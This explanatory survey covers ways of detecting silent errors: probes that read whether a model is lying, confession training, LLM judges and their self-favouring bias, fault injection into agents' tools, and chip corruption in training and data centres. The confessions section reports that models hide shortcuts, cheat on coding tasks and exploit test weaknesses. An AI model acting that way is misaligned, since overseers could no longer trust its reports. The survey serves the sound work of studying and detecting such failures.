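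In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on the activations of models processing true and false statements. The probes classified statements on new topics correctly 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) responded in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes trained on plain statements could fail on the same statements with a "not" added. A probe that had learned to recognize truth would have reversed its classification, so these probes had apparently learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

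Later probes became more accurate, partly because researchers learned which tokens to probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as the year in a sentence about a treaty. Probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another, so an engineer can't assume that a probe trained on trivia will work on medical questions. But in some cases the activations favored the right answer even though the model consistently wrote a wrong one. Repeated sampling would miss such an error because the samples agree, but a probe might catch it.

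*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies probes to long answers. The researchers had a model with web search check the names, dates and citations in other models' text, then trained probes to recognize the invented ones as a model writes them. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probe can also mark the exact words that a reader should doubt.

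The labels in that experiment came from outside the model, so a probe could in principle learn signs of error unrelated to the model's doubt. But the probe can't catch a false belief if the activations look the same as for a true one, and the monitor that Liu and colleagues used for unsolvable problems has the same limit.

### A separate report trained for honesty

Models can also fail in ways they have enough information to report, such as skipping a step or exploiting a weakness in a test. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get models to report such failures. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts.

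Ordinary training can reward a model for hiding its shortcuts, because an answer that looks good gets a higher score. Joglekar and colleagues therefore reward the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that has cheated on a coding task can then admit it without losing any reward.

They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the detection rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. With a 4.4% rate, a model that misbehaves half the time confesses to 91% of its misbehavior, while one that misbehaves 10% of the time confesses to only 56%. The 4.4% also leaves out false alarms, in which a model confesses to something it did not do.

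The training made the model only modestly more honest, because it already confessed often when asked in this format. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a separate place to confess, since an answer written to please the user often lacks one.

A confession works for faults that the model can recognize. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the customer who bought two lamps. If it never opened the order history, it can say so, and an employee will know to look. If it read the history and wrongly concluded that the second lamp was a mistake, it will honestly report that everything went well. Confessions therefore complement sampling, which can expose a guess that the model doesn't report but not a step that it skipped.

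### A second model as judge

A second model with different weights can judge the first model's answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But people may prefer a fluent wrong answer, so this agreement is weak evidence that a second model can detect silent errors.

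*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, in which the judge chooses between an objectively right answer and a wrong one to questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and programming. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose correctly about 75% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current judges, but they show that a judge can match people's preferences well and still be bad at finding errors.

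A judge model often has to know the answer to recognize a wrong one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges agreed less with human experts on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judge a correct reference answer helped so much that a weaker judge with a good reference could outperform a stronger judge with a model-written one. In practice, though, someone who already has the reference answer usually doesn't need to ask the question.

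Judges have biases as well. Zheng and colleagues found that some favored whichever answer came first. They suggested asking twice with the order reversed and declaring a winner only if the verdicts agree. Like Schneider's comparison of two copies, this exposes disagreements, but not a bias that favors the same answer both times.

One such preference is for the judge's own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that models rated their own summaries above those of others even when people considered the two equally good, and that models favored their own text more strongly as they became better at recognizing it. Using a judge from another company helps only partly. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes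 resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. A judge is therefore most lenient toward the errors it is likely to make itself. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, much as Kim, Garg and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

Research proposals are harder still to judge, because nobody can run a test or look up the answer. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time. Since 60% was the best result among several models, the evidence that any of them beat chance is weak.

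Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it, at a time when models were proving famous theorems. Proof checkers let developers reward a model for correct proofs and let users reject incorrect ones. For research proposals, the experts' labels are the only standard, and the 77% estimate for people implies that even a careful human judge would disagree with those labels on nearly one pair in four.

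## Experiments that plant faults and watch for a signal

When experts disagree about which answers are wrong, nobody can say exactly how many errors a check has missed. Fault injection, which engineers have long used to test hardware, avoids this problem because the experimenter puts known faults into a working system and observes which ones produce a signal. The share that do is the detection rate.

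Ordinary use rarely reveals what share of errors a check detects. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that checks the responses agents get from their tools. The program flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, but nobody knew how many of the responses were wrong, so the result gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

In a fault-injection experiment, the experimenter decides how many faults to plant, so the results cannot show how common such faults are. A check that misses 40% of wrong values lets through 400 of them in a million calls if one call in a thousand returns a wrong value, but 40,000 if one in ten does.

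The detection rate also depends on which faults the experimenter chooses. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector for agents that copy figures from technical datasheets without checking them properly. It planted failures by removing the agents' tools for navigating or cross-checking, and the detector caught every one that finished without an error. The paper acknowledges that this perfect score was guaranteed, because the detector's rules check for the use of those same tools. The detector would miss an agent that used the tools on the wrong document. *Outcome Monitors* used a harder test, with faults copied from real incidents and written without reference to the detector's rules. The detector in that test caught about 46% of them.

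### Loud and quiet failures

Suppose the shop's agent looks up the customer who bought two lamps. If the order system times out, the agent gets an error message, but if it returns an order history with one lamp missing, the reply looks normal and the second charge looks like a mistake.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared loud faults, which produce an error message, with quiet ones, which do not. Six models worked through 24 tasks from a public benchmark that simulates file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. In most trials, software placed between the agent and its tools introduced one fault and then let later calls work normally. The three loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet fault let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from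 a list.

There were 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 in which the agent never triggered the planned fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Normal result, no fault planted | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three loud faults were within a point of each other, although each fault required a different response. Timing does not explain the gap either, because timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the second step.

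The last row gives a baseline for the other two. If agents would have complained about 26.8% of results anyway, the wrong value itself prompted a complaint in about 44% of the remaining trials, compared with 88% for an explicit error.

Noticing a fault is also different from recovering from it. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the simulated service in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices are partly random. Wrong values barely lowered this rate (to 60.4%), while a missing tool lowered it to 39.9%. But this measure leaves out what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user, the account is unchanged, so the trial can still count as recovered.

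### What counted as noticing

Kraishan used a language model to judge whether the agent had treated a tool's result as a problem. The judge's input was one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, with no indication of whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also labeled 92 trials by hand, and 85.9% of those labels matched the judge's. That is good enough to establish a gap of 32 points, but some of the complaints about normal results may be the judge's mistakes.

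An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing. This is the right rule for users, who can't act on a doubt they never hear about, but it is less suitable for measuring what a model can recognize. Some of the altered values may also have been impossible to catch, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100%. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but a share price 30% too high may look fine to anyone who hasn't seen the real one.

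The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning and an ordinary version from the same family. In all three pairs, the reasoning version noticed faults less often, by 6.2 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.0 for DeepSeek and 16.6 for Qwen3. The DeepSeek difference could easily be due to chance, and its reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as plain text, which the software did not execute.

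The reasoning versions were also 10.4 points more likely to take a different action after the fault, yet they recovered no more often. Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model find alternatives more than it helps the model check results. But while a different action after a loud fault usually means that the agent is trying something else, after a quiet fault it can also mean that the agent accepted the wrong value and moved on to the next step. Noticing fewer faults and changing actions more often may therefore partly be the same behavior. Three pairs of models are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning, but these results don't support choosing a reasoning model in the hope that it will be more careful with its tools.

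### Whether a warning helps

In a second set of 480 trials, Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' instructions asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The ordinary model's noticing rate rose by 0.6 percentage points and the reasoning model's by 2.5, differences that could be due to chance. For wrong values alone, the two models' combined rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

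An older experiment had more success. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, flipped the sign or made the number much too large or small. Models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, even on problems they could solve without a calculator. Sun and colleagues then warned the models that the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers and asked them to verify the output. When the models also reasoned step by step, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, already at 86%, gained three points.

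Sun and colleagues also had models simply accept or reject the calculator's output, half of which was wrong. Warnings made the smaller models reject far too many results, including many correct ones. An experiment with only wrong results would not have revealed this.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 400 tasks in the ToolMaze benchmark. The tools returned either explicit errors or plausible wrong results, and each kind of fault either disappeared on a second try or lasted. The table shows how often the models recovered when their instructions included a warning that tools might fail. Recovery meant retrying, finding another route or sensibly giving up.

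| Average recovery rate, with a warning | Explicit error | Plausible wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears on a second try | 81% | 28% |
| Fault lasts | 38% | 18% |

A single retry would have fixed every fault in the first row. The models usually retried after an error message, but they rarely had a reason to retry after a wrong result.

The warning greatly helped some models. When a retry would have fixed a wrong result, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 6.75% of the tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%. Zhu and colleagues describe recovery as a bottleneck that prompting does not address. That is too pessimistic for the first two models, although both still fell far short of the 71% and 77% they completed without faults.

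The different results have several possible explanations:

- **The task:** Sun and colleagues' models had one number to judge and could often work out the answer themselves. Kraishan's agents had to spot the problem in the middle of a longer job, often with nothing to compare the value with.
- **The warning:** Zhu and colleagues' prompt said that tools might fail and outlined what to do about it. Kraishan's line only asked for a check, and the standard instructions already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the comparison group had a mild warning too.
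- **The faults:** One of Zhu and colleagues' examples of a wrong result is a negative stock count, which is impossible. A warning to look for bad values helps more when a value looks bad.
- **The models:** Kraishan tested the extra line on one small model with and without reasoning, and ToolMaze shows that models respond very differently to the same warning.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), giving agents structured information about how to recover raised the robustness score by 16.8 points, which supports the second explanation.

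Many fault-injection studies measure only whether the agent finishes its task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) planted timeouts, rate limits, incomplete responses and changed data formats in some of its 1,280 runs. Agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. But these counts cover only explicit errors, so they don't show how often an agent noticed an incomplete response. Task completion is also a poor measure of whether an agent noticed a fault. In the incident-based test in *Outcome Monitors*, wrong values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed.

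### What a defective chip does to training

Faults can also enter a language model during training, which repeats a cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how badly it predicted. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the loss, and then adjusts the weights slightly. Engineers watch the loss, which normally falls fairly smoothly, so a sudden jump is the usual sign of trouble.

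Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong value without signaling an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied it using real defects rather than planted faults. They borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy machine running the same training. They made the computation deterministic, so any difference between the two came from the defect.

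On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the forward pass were wrong, while several machines showed no errors there. Some values were off by a factor of more than 100. Yet the total error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When models were trained from scratch, the loss on all 15 machines looked the same as on healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the models trained on healthy machines.

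Weights can drift without harming a model, since many different sets of weights work equally well. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy machines. Their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on one task, the loss jumped on several machines. It recovered on most of them, but on one the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong.

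Measuring the corruption could also make it rarer, because stopping often to compare values reduced the load on the chips. One machine that made errors at every step under normal load made them only rarely during these measurements. A test that runs a chip under reduced load can therefore miss its faults.

### Which faults show in the loss

Experiments on defective machines are realistic, but the experimenter cannot choose where the faults occur. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits during matrix multiplication on a healthy chip. Each number in the multiplication has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale and fraction bits that give its digits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss, because one such flip can multiply a number by 65,536 or more.

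Faults in the forward pass mostly had little lasting effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass did more harm because they directly corrupted the gradient and therefore the weights. Clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks any gradient above a set size, contained most of the damage. But if the gradient is infinite, clipping multiplies it by zero. The model then learns nothing from that batch, and its weights keep moving in the direction of earlier updates. In a large training run, one faulty chip could waste a step's work by thousands of others this way.

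Those faults were temporary, but in *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects, which can corrupt calculations throughout a run. They took error patterns from a detailed simulation of an Nvidia H100 chip and planted them in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. The runs went wrong in four ways. "NaN" stands for "not a number", the value a chip returns for an undefined calculation.

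| Pattern | What the loss does | NaNs |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Jumps, then returns to normal | A few |
| Spike and degrade | Jumps repeatedly, then keeps rising | Many |
| Silent degradation | Settles above its normal level | None |
| Gradual drift | Looks normal | None |

An engineer could recognize silent degradation only by knowing what the loss should have been, and nobody knows that for a model being trained for the first time.

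How often the damage stayed hidden depended on the number format. The table gives results for the smaller model. Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text. Tyagi and colleagues treated perplexity changes of up to 1% as normal variation.

| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
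| BF16 (16 bits, more of them for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

With FP8, nearly all the runs that visibly went wrong crashed, while with FP16 only about 60% did. FP8 is therefore closer to fail-stop, but it also loses the most runs. An engineer who can restart from a recent backup may prefer a crash to weeks of training that produce a slightly worse model. Faults could also do damage that barely showed in perplexity. When Tyagi and colleagues tested versions of the larger model, some with near-normal perplexity did worse than fault-free ones on two language tests.

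*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how a fault's effect depends on which part of the model it hits. In attention, the model compares numbers called queries and keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then uses these weights to combine other numbers called values. Corrupted values made the loss jump, but the effect faded. The most lasting damage came from corrupted queries and keys, which barely moved the loss at first.

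The reason is the step between them, a function called softmax, which turns the comparisons into weights that are never negative and always add up to one. If the comparisons are wrong but finite, the weights are wrong too, but they still meet both conditions. The wrong words then influence the result, but no later value in the calculation looks unusually large.

### What the detectors catch and what they cost

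Xia and colleagues compared several defenses on a model with about a billion parameters. They planted 813 faults in each run, and each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 numbers in one part of the model.

| Defense | Extra running time | Rise in perplexity, 10 numbers | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
| Watch for jumps in the loss | About 0% | 4.03 | 27.6 |
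| Watch for NaNs and infinities | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | None | 0.17 |

The two checks with the lowest overhead prevented complete failure under heavy corruption but did almost nothing against small faults. The NaN check does better against some permanent defects. Tyagi and colleagues found that skipping any step with a NaN in the loss let many runs recover that would otherwise have crashed, though some still ended with badly degraded models.

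Altenbernd and colleagues' detector checks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeats the training step when it finds one. In their own tests, it added only about 1% overhead and returned the final loss to normal, but they planted the faults in the two places where faults did the most harm.

TrainSDC combines three defenses. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares compact fingerprints of the results. It also measures how much the numbers grow in four of the model's layers, compares this across the machines training together, and repeats the step if one machine stands out. The third defense makes faults in the backward pass less harmful without detecting them. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same amount afterward. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, and the reverse flip shrinks it.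 Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0. The scaling raises the exponents, so a flip during the backward pass is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

This third defense provided most of the protection against small faults. Used alone, it limited the rise in perplexity to 0.07. The alarms detected 86% of the large faults in the forward pass but only 43% of the small ones. However, they detected every fault planted directly in the queries and keys, and most of the faults they missed did little lasting harm.

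There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps across two models. Real faults may be much rarer than that. Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models, so most alarms in a real run could be false. People would soon ignore such warnings, but here the computer only repeats one step after each false alarm, which at this rate would add less than 0.1% to the training time.

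Repeating a calculation works if the fault has gone by the second attempt. Both Altenbernd's and Xia's groups switched off their planted faults before repeating a step. A permanently defective circuit might make the same error twice, so the results would match. Ma and colleagues recommend repeating some of the work on a different machine and comparing the results. They had also tried Huang and Abraham's 1984 method of using checksums on matrix multiplication, but it did not reliably detect the corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the defects were in parts of the chips that the checksums do not cover.

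### Wrong values in the right form

A NaN in training and an error message from a tool are both easy to recognize without knowing the right answer. A wrong softmax weight and a wrong balance from a bank's software have the form that the next step expects, so they tend to go undetected. In *Outcome Monitors*, one detector showed the same difference on incident-based faults. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule for structured values, but only 6 of 27 that changed something inside plausible text.

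Engineers training a model can repeat a step exactly and treat any difference as an error. An agent can repeat a tool call too, but if the database holds an outdated value, both answers will be the same and the comparison won't reveal the error.

A tool's designer can still turn some quiet faults into loud ones. The shop's order system could return the number of items along with the list. If a lamp is missing from the list, an ordinary program will detect the mismatch and send the agent an error message. Kraishan's agents noticed this kind of error message 91% of the time. The count has to come from a separate record, or it will match the shortened list.

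## Observations of chips that miscompute in data centres

Planting faults in a system shows which errors would be conspicuous, but not how often errors happen in ordinary use. Defective processors are rare, so only companies that run very large numbers of them can measure the rate. Several have published figures and described how a defective chip can stay in service for months.

### Two reports from 2021

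Schneider wrote in 1984 that real processors are not fail-stop, but most software still assumes they are. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reported that this assumption was false for some of Google's processors. A server's processor has many cores, each of which executes instructions. Some of Google's cores had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally computed a wrong result, often with no other symptom. Google called these cores "mercurial". A defect might affect only certain components of a core, so a small change to a program could make the core much more or less reliable.

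Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* repeats a story from Google's Peter Hochschild about a core that encrypted data incorrectly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. Any self-check that depends on the faulty part risks missing the error. In this case, a program that tested its work by decrypting the data on that core would have recovered the original and found nothing wrong.

In the same year, Facebook (now Meta) published a case in which a wrong calculation led to missing data. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, both summarize it. The error spread in four steps:

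1. Before unpacking a compressed file, a program calculated the file's size.
2. A defective processor got the calculation wrong. For example, it gave 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the right answer is about 156.
3. A size of zero normally means that a file is empty, so the program skipped the file.
4. Rows went missing from a database, and the application that relied on it lost data.

After the second step, all the software worked as designed. Zero is a valid file size, so nothing raised an error. The first visible symptom was in a database, far from the defective chip. Engineers can take months to trace such an error to its source.

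A defect can also affect the error check itself. Wang and colleagues describe a storage application at Alibaba Cloud that kept reporting corrupted data because the checksums did not match. After weeks of debugging, engineers found that one processor sometimes calculated the checksums wrongly. The false alarms triggered repeated requests that slowed the service, but they eventually led the engineers to the defective chip.

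### How many chips are defective

In 2021, Google estimated "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". Wang and colleagues later tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the manufacturer, and found that 3.61 in 10,000 silently corrupted data. In July 2025, Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. By comparison, engineers had reduced bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays to about one fault per million devices.

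*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from Google. Factory tests miss manufacturing defects in an estimated 5,000 chips per million, while the industry expects at most 100 to 500. Most of these defective chips crash, hang or trigger a hardware error signal, but about 1,000 of the 5,000 silently corrupt data.

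| Source | What it counts | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Alibaba) | Processors that silently corrupt data | 361 |
| Meta | Devices that silently corrupt data | About 1,000 |
| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | Chips that silently corrupt data | About 1,000 |
| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | All chips with defects that factory tests missed | About 5,000 |

The mix of chips alone could explain why Alibaba's rate is about a third of Google's. The rate ranged from 8.2 to 929 per million among Alibaba's nine processor designs, and from 318 to 1,857 per million among Google's eleven platforms. Alibaba's newer designs did not have lower rates than its older ones. The counts also depend on how thoroughly each company tested its chips. Wang and colleagues know of defects that their test programs could not detect, and Mitra and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. Defects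 in older platforms have also had more time to show up.

The companies differ even more in when they found the problems. Alibaba found 90% of its defective processors before putting them into service. On one of Google's server platforms, testing before service found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, investigations of suspicious events such as crashes found 49%, and checks built into important software found the remaining 10%.

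These percentages are not directly comparable. Google's figures cover all kinds of defects and only a few days of testing after installation, whereas Alibaba tested its processors at three stages before using them. Alibaba also relied mainly on the same test programs before and during service. Defects that those programs cannot detect never enter the count, so a high share of early detections can mean either that the early tests are good or that the later ones are weak.

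The number of defective chips also doesn't show how many wrong results they produce. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) noted in *Veritas* that there were no public data on how often silent corruption affected programs in large fleets. Mitra and colleagues later reported a median rate for known defective processors of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or one every 51 days. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of a million had this error rate, they would produce about 20 wrong results a day. This estimate is rough because real programs use the chips differently from tests and the worst chips make far more errors than the median.

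### Deep tests and quick tests

Meta tests its processors with two programs. Fleetscanner runs tests lasting minutes on machines that are out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. Ripple runs tests lasting at most hundreds of milliseconds alongside live work. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects.

| | Idle machines (Fleetscanner) | Live service (Ripple) |
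|---|---|---|
| Share of known defective processors detected | 93% | 77% |
| Detected by this method only | 23% | 7% |
| Time to detect the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | 15 days |

The tests on idle machines can run longer and interfere more with the machine, so they find more defects. But a machine must wait for its next maintenance, which Meta (2022) said came about once every 180 days on average. If a chip becomes defective at a random point between regular tests, it will stay in use for about 90 days on average before the next one. The quick tests reach the whole fleet sooner. They also catch some defects that the long tests miss, because switching between tests and live work itself triggers them.

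The percentages exclude defective processors that both methods missed, so the true detection rates are lower by an unknown amount.

By 2025, Meta was testing its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, while machines were idle, which cuts the average wait for a test to less than a month. It had also added Hardware Sentinel, a program that analyzes crashes and other software exceptions to find ones that cluster on a particular core, without running tests. Meta reported that the program outperformed the testing methods by 41%.

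A more recent study, *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), examined silent corruption in a large fleet. It recommends testing continuously with a variety of complex tests, according to *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026).

### Repeating an instruction on the same chip

ITHICA, a tool from Vavelidou and colleagues at Stanford and Google, turns ordinary programs into tests for defective chips. It inserts a second copy of many of a program's instructions and compares the results. A defective chip could make the same error twice, but the result often depends on what else the chip has just been doing, so the two copies can disagree.

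The researchers tried the tool on more than 3,000 Google servers that other methods had already flagged as suspect or defective. Its checks caught 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs. Only one of the servers they analyzed made errors when a test repeated a single instruction. The others made errors only when running longer sequences of instructions, and sometimes only when running a whole program.

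ITHICA cannot detect an error that a chip makes every time. Vavelidou and colleagues argue that such errors are less of a problem because factory tests find them more easily, so the defective chips that reach a data center tend to err inconsistently. Repeated sampling of a language model can likewise detect inconsistent errors but not consistent ones. This gap matters more for language models than for chips, because no comparable test removes most of a model's consistent errors before release.

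### Defective GPUs in training at ByteDance

Companies train language models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from clusters at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They also cite Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs. Hardware failed about every 2.8 hours, and silent corruption by GPUs accounted for 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. Google's estimate for Gemini is similar.

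Ten of the GPUs failed offline tests that used real workloads, and the other 13 disrupted live training. Some of these caused crashes, which showed that something was wrong but were misleading about where. In one case, a GPU corrupted a calculation, and the program stopped a few steps later, in correct code, because two blocks of data had different sizes. Engineers usually suspected a software bug first and could spend days or weeks looking for it.

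In another case, the loss jumped during training. Engineers restarted from the same saved copy of the model until they had ten runs. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs, at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the machines offline.

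A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before installation, another quarter in the first two months, another 10% by six months, and 40% around a year after installation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late cases to wear, because the manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues attribute most early failures in Google's fleet to manufacturing defects, including those in weak chips that pass their tests and then deteriorate. Some of ByteDance's late cases may also have involved chips that were defective from the start but did not receive the data that trigger the defect until later. Under all of these explanations, chips need further testing after installation.

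The errors depended heavily on the data. One GPU made errors smaller than 0.001 in a standard matrix multiplication, and only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When the researchers replayed the work that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs produced errors every time, while the rarest error occurred about once in 100 million replays. Temperature readings and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

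This explains why generic stress tests, which make a chip do intensive arithmetic for a long time, did so badly.

| Method | Share of defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a common stress test | 20% |
| Standard hardware diagnostics | 30% |
| Stress test with inputs chosen to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradient | 25% |
| Checking whether the optimizer's values exceed calculated limits | 50% |
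| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |

Even the best of the three stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Hardware Sentinel, which did well in Meta's own comparison, came last. It relies on unusual events in the logs, but these GPUs mostly corrupted data without producing such events, or produced them too late.

### Finding the defective chip by replay

ByteDance's remedy, called SDCHunter, replays the exact work that went wrong:

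1. **Make training deterministic.** The software fixes the random choices, the order of additions and the order of messages between machines, so that healthy hardware always gives bit-for-bit identical results. This setting stays on during normal training, because a replay has to repeat the same operations.
2. **Run two replicas.** When something looks suspicious, the system returns to a recent saved copy of the model. It divides the cluster into two replicas and gives both the same batch of data.
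3. **Compare hashes.** Each replica calculates hashes, or short fingerprints, of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If two hashes differ, a chip in one of the replicas has made an error. When it isn't clear which replica is wrong, a third one on spare machines settles the matter.
4. **Remove the suspect group.** Training resumes without the machines in that group, before anyone knows which GPU is defective.
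5. **Replay the faulty step.** Offline, the system repeats the step on the suspect group and on a healthy one. It compares them layer by layer, and the first difference leads to the defective GPU. Further replays confirm the diagnosis.

The coarse comparison comes first because checking after every operation would make training take almost eight times as long. Comparing hashes only between stages added less than 4% to training time. Training resumed within an hour, and an offline search for the faulty GPU took less than another hour, compared with days before.

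Determinism slowed training by less than 0.01%, far less than the 34% slowdown LMSYS reported for answering users' requests, probably because batch sizes in training are known in advance. It also cut debugging time by 70%, since engineers could tell a software bug from a hardware fault by repeating a few steps.

SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defective GPUs in the comparison, but these may have been only the GPUs it had already found. The percentages in the table fit a set of 40 GPUs, the number SDCHunter had identified in production. A better guide is its detection rate for deliberately injected faults, which was 91%, compared with 16% for monitoring the loss.

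The system also waits for a symptom such as a crash or a jump in the loss. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in training by 1% or 10%, the effect on the loss was small and became harder to see as training continued, so corruption like this might never trigger a replay. And if all the replicas made the same error, their hashes would match. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. If it happens, they fall back on machines known to be good.

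### Three bugs in serving Claude

Faults can also enter after training, when a company runs the finished model for its users. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. The model's weights were fine, and the faults were in the software and configuration around them:

- **Routing:** Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic.
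- **Corrupted output:** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question.
- **Token selection:** A change to the code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the software could overlook the most probable next token.

Thai characters in an English answer are conspicuous, but a misrouted request could produce an ordinary-looking answer that was worse than usual. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems.

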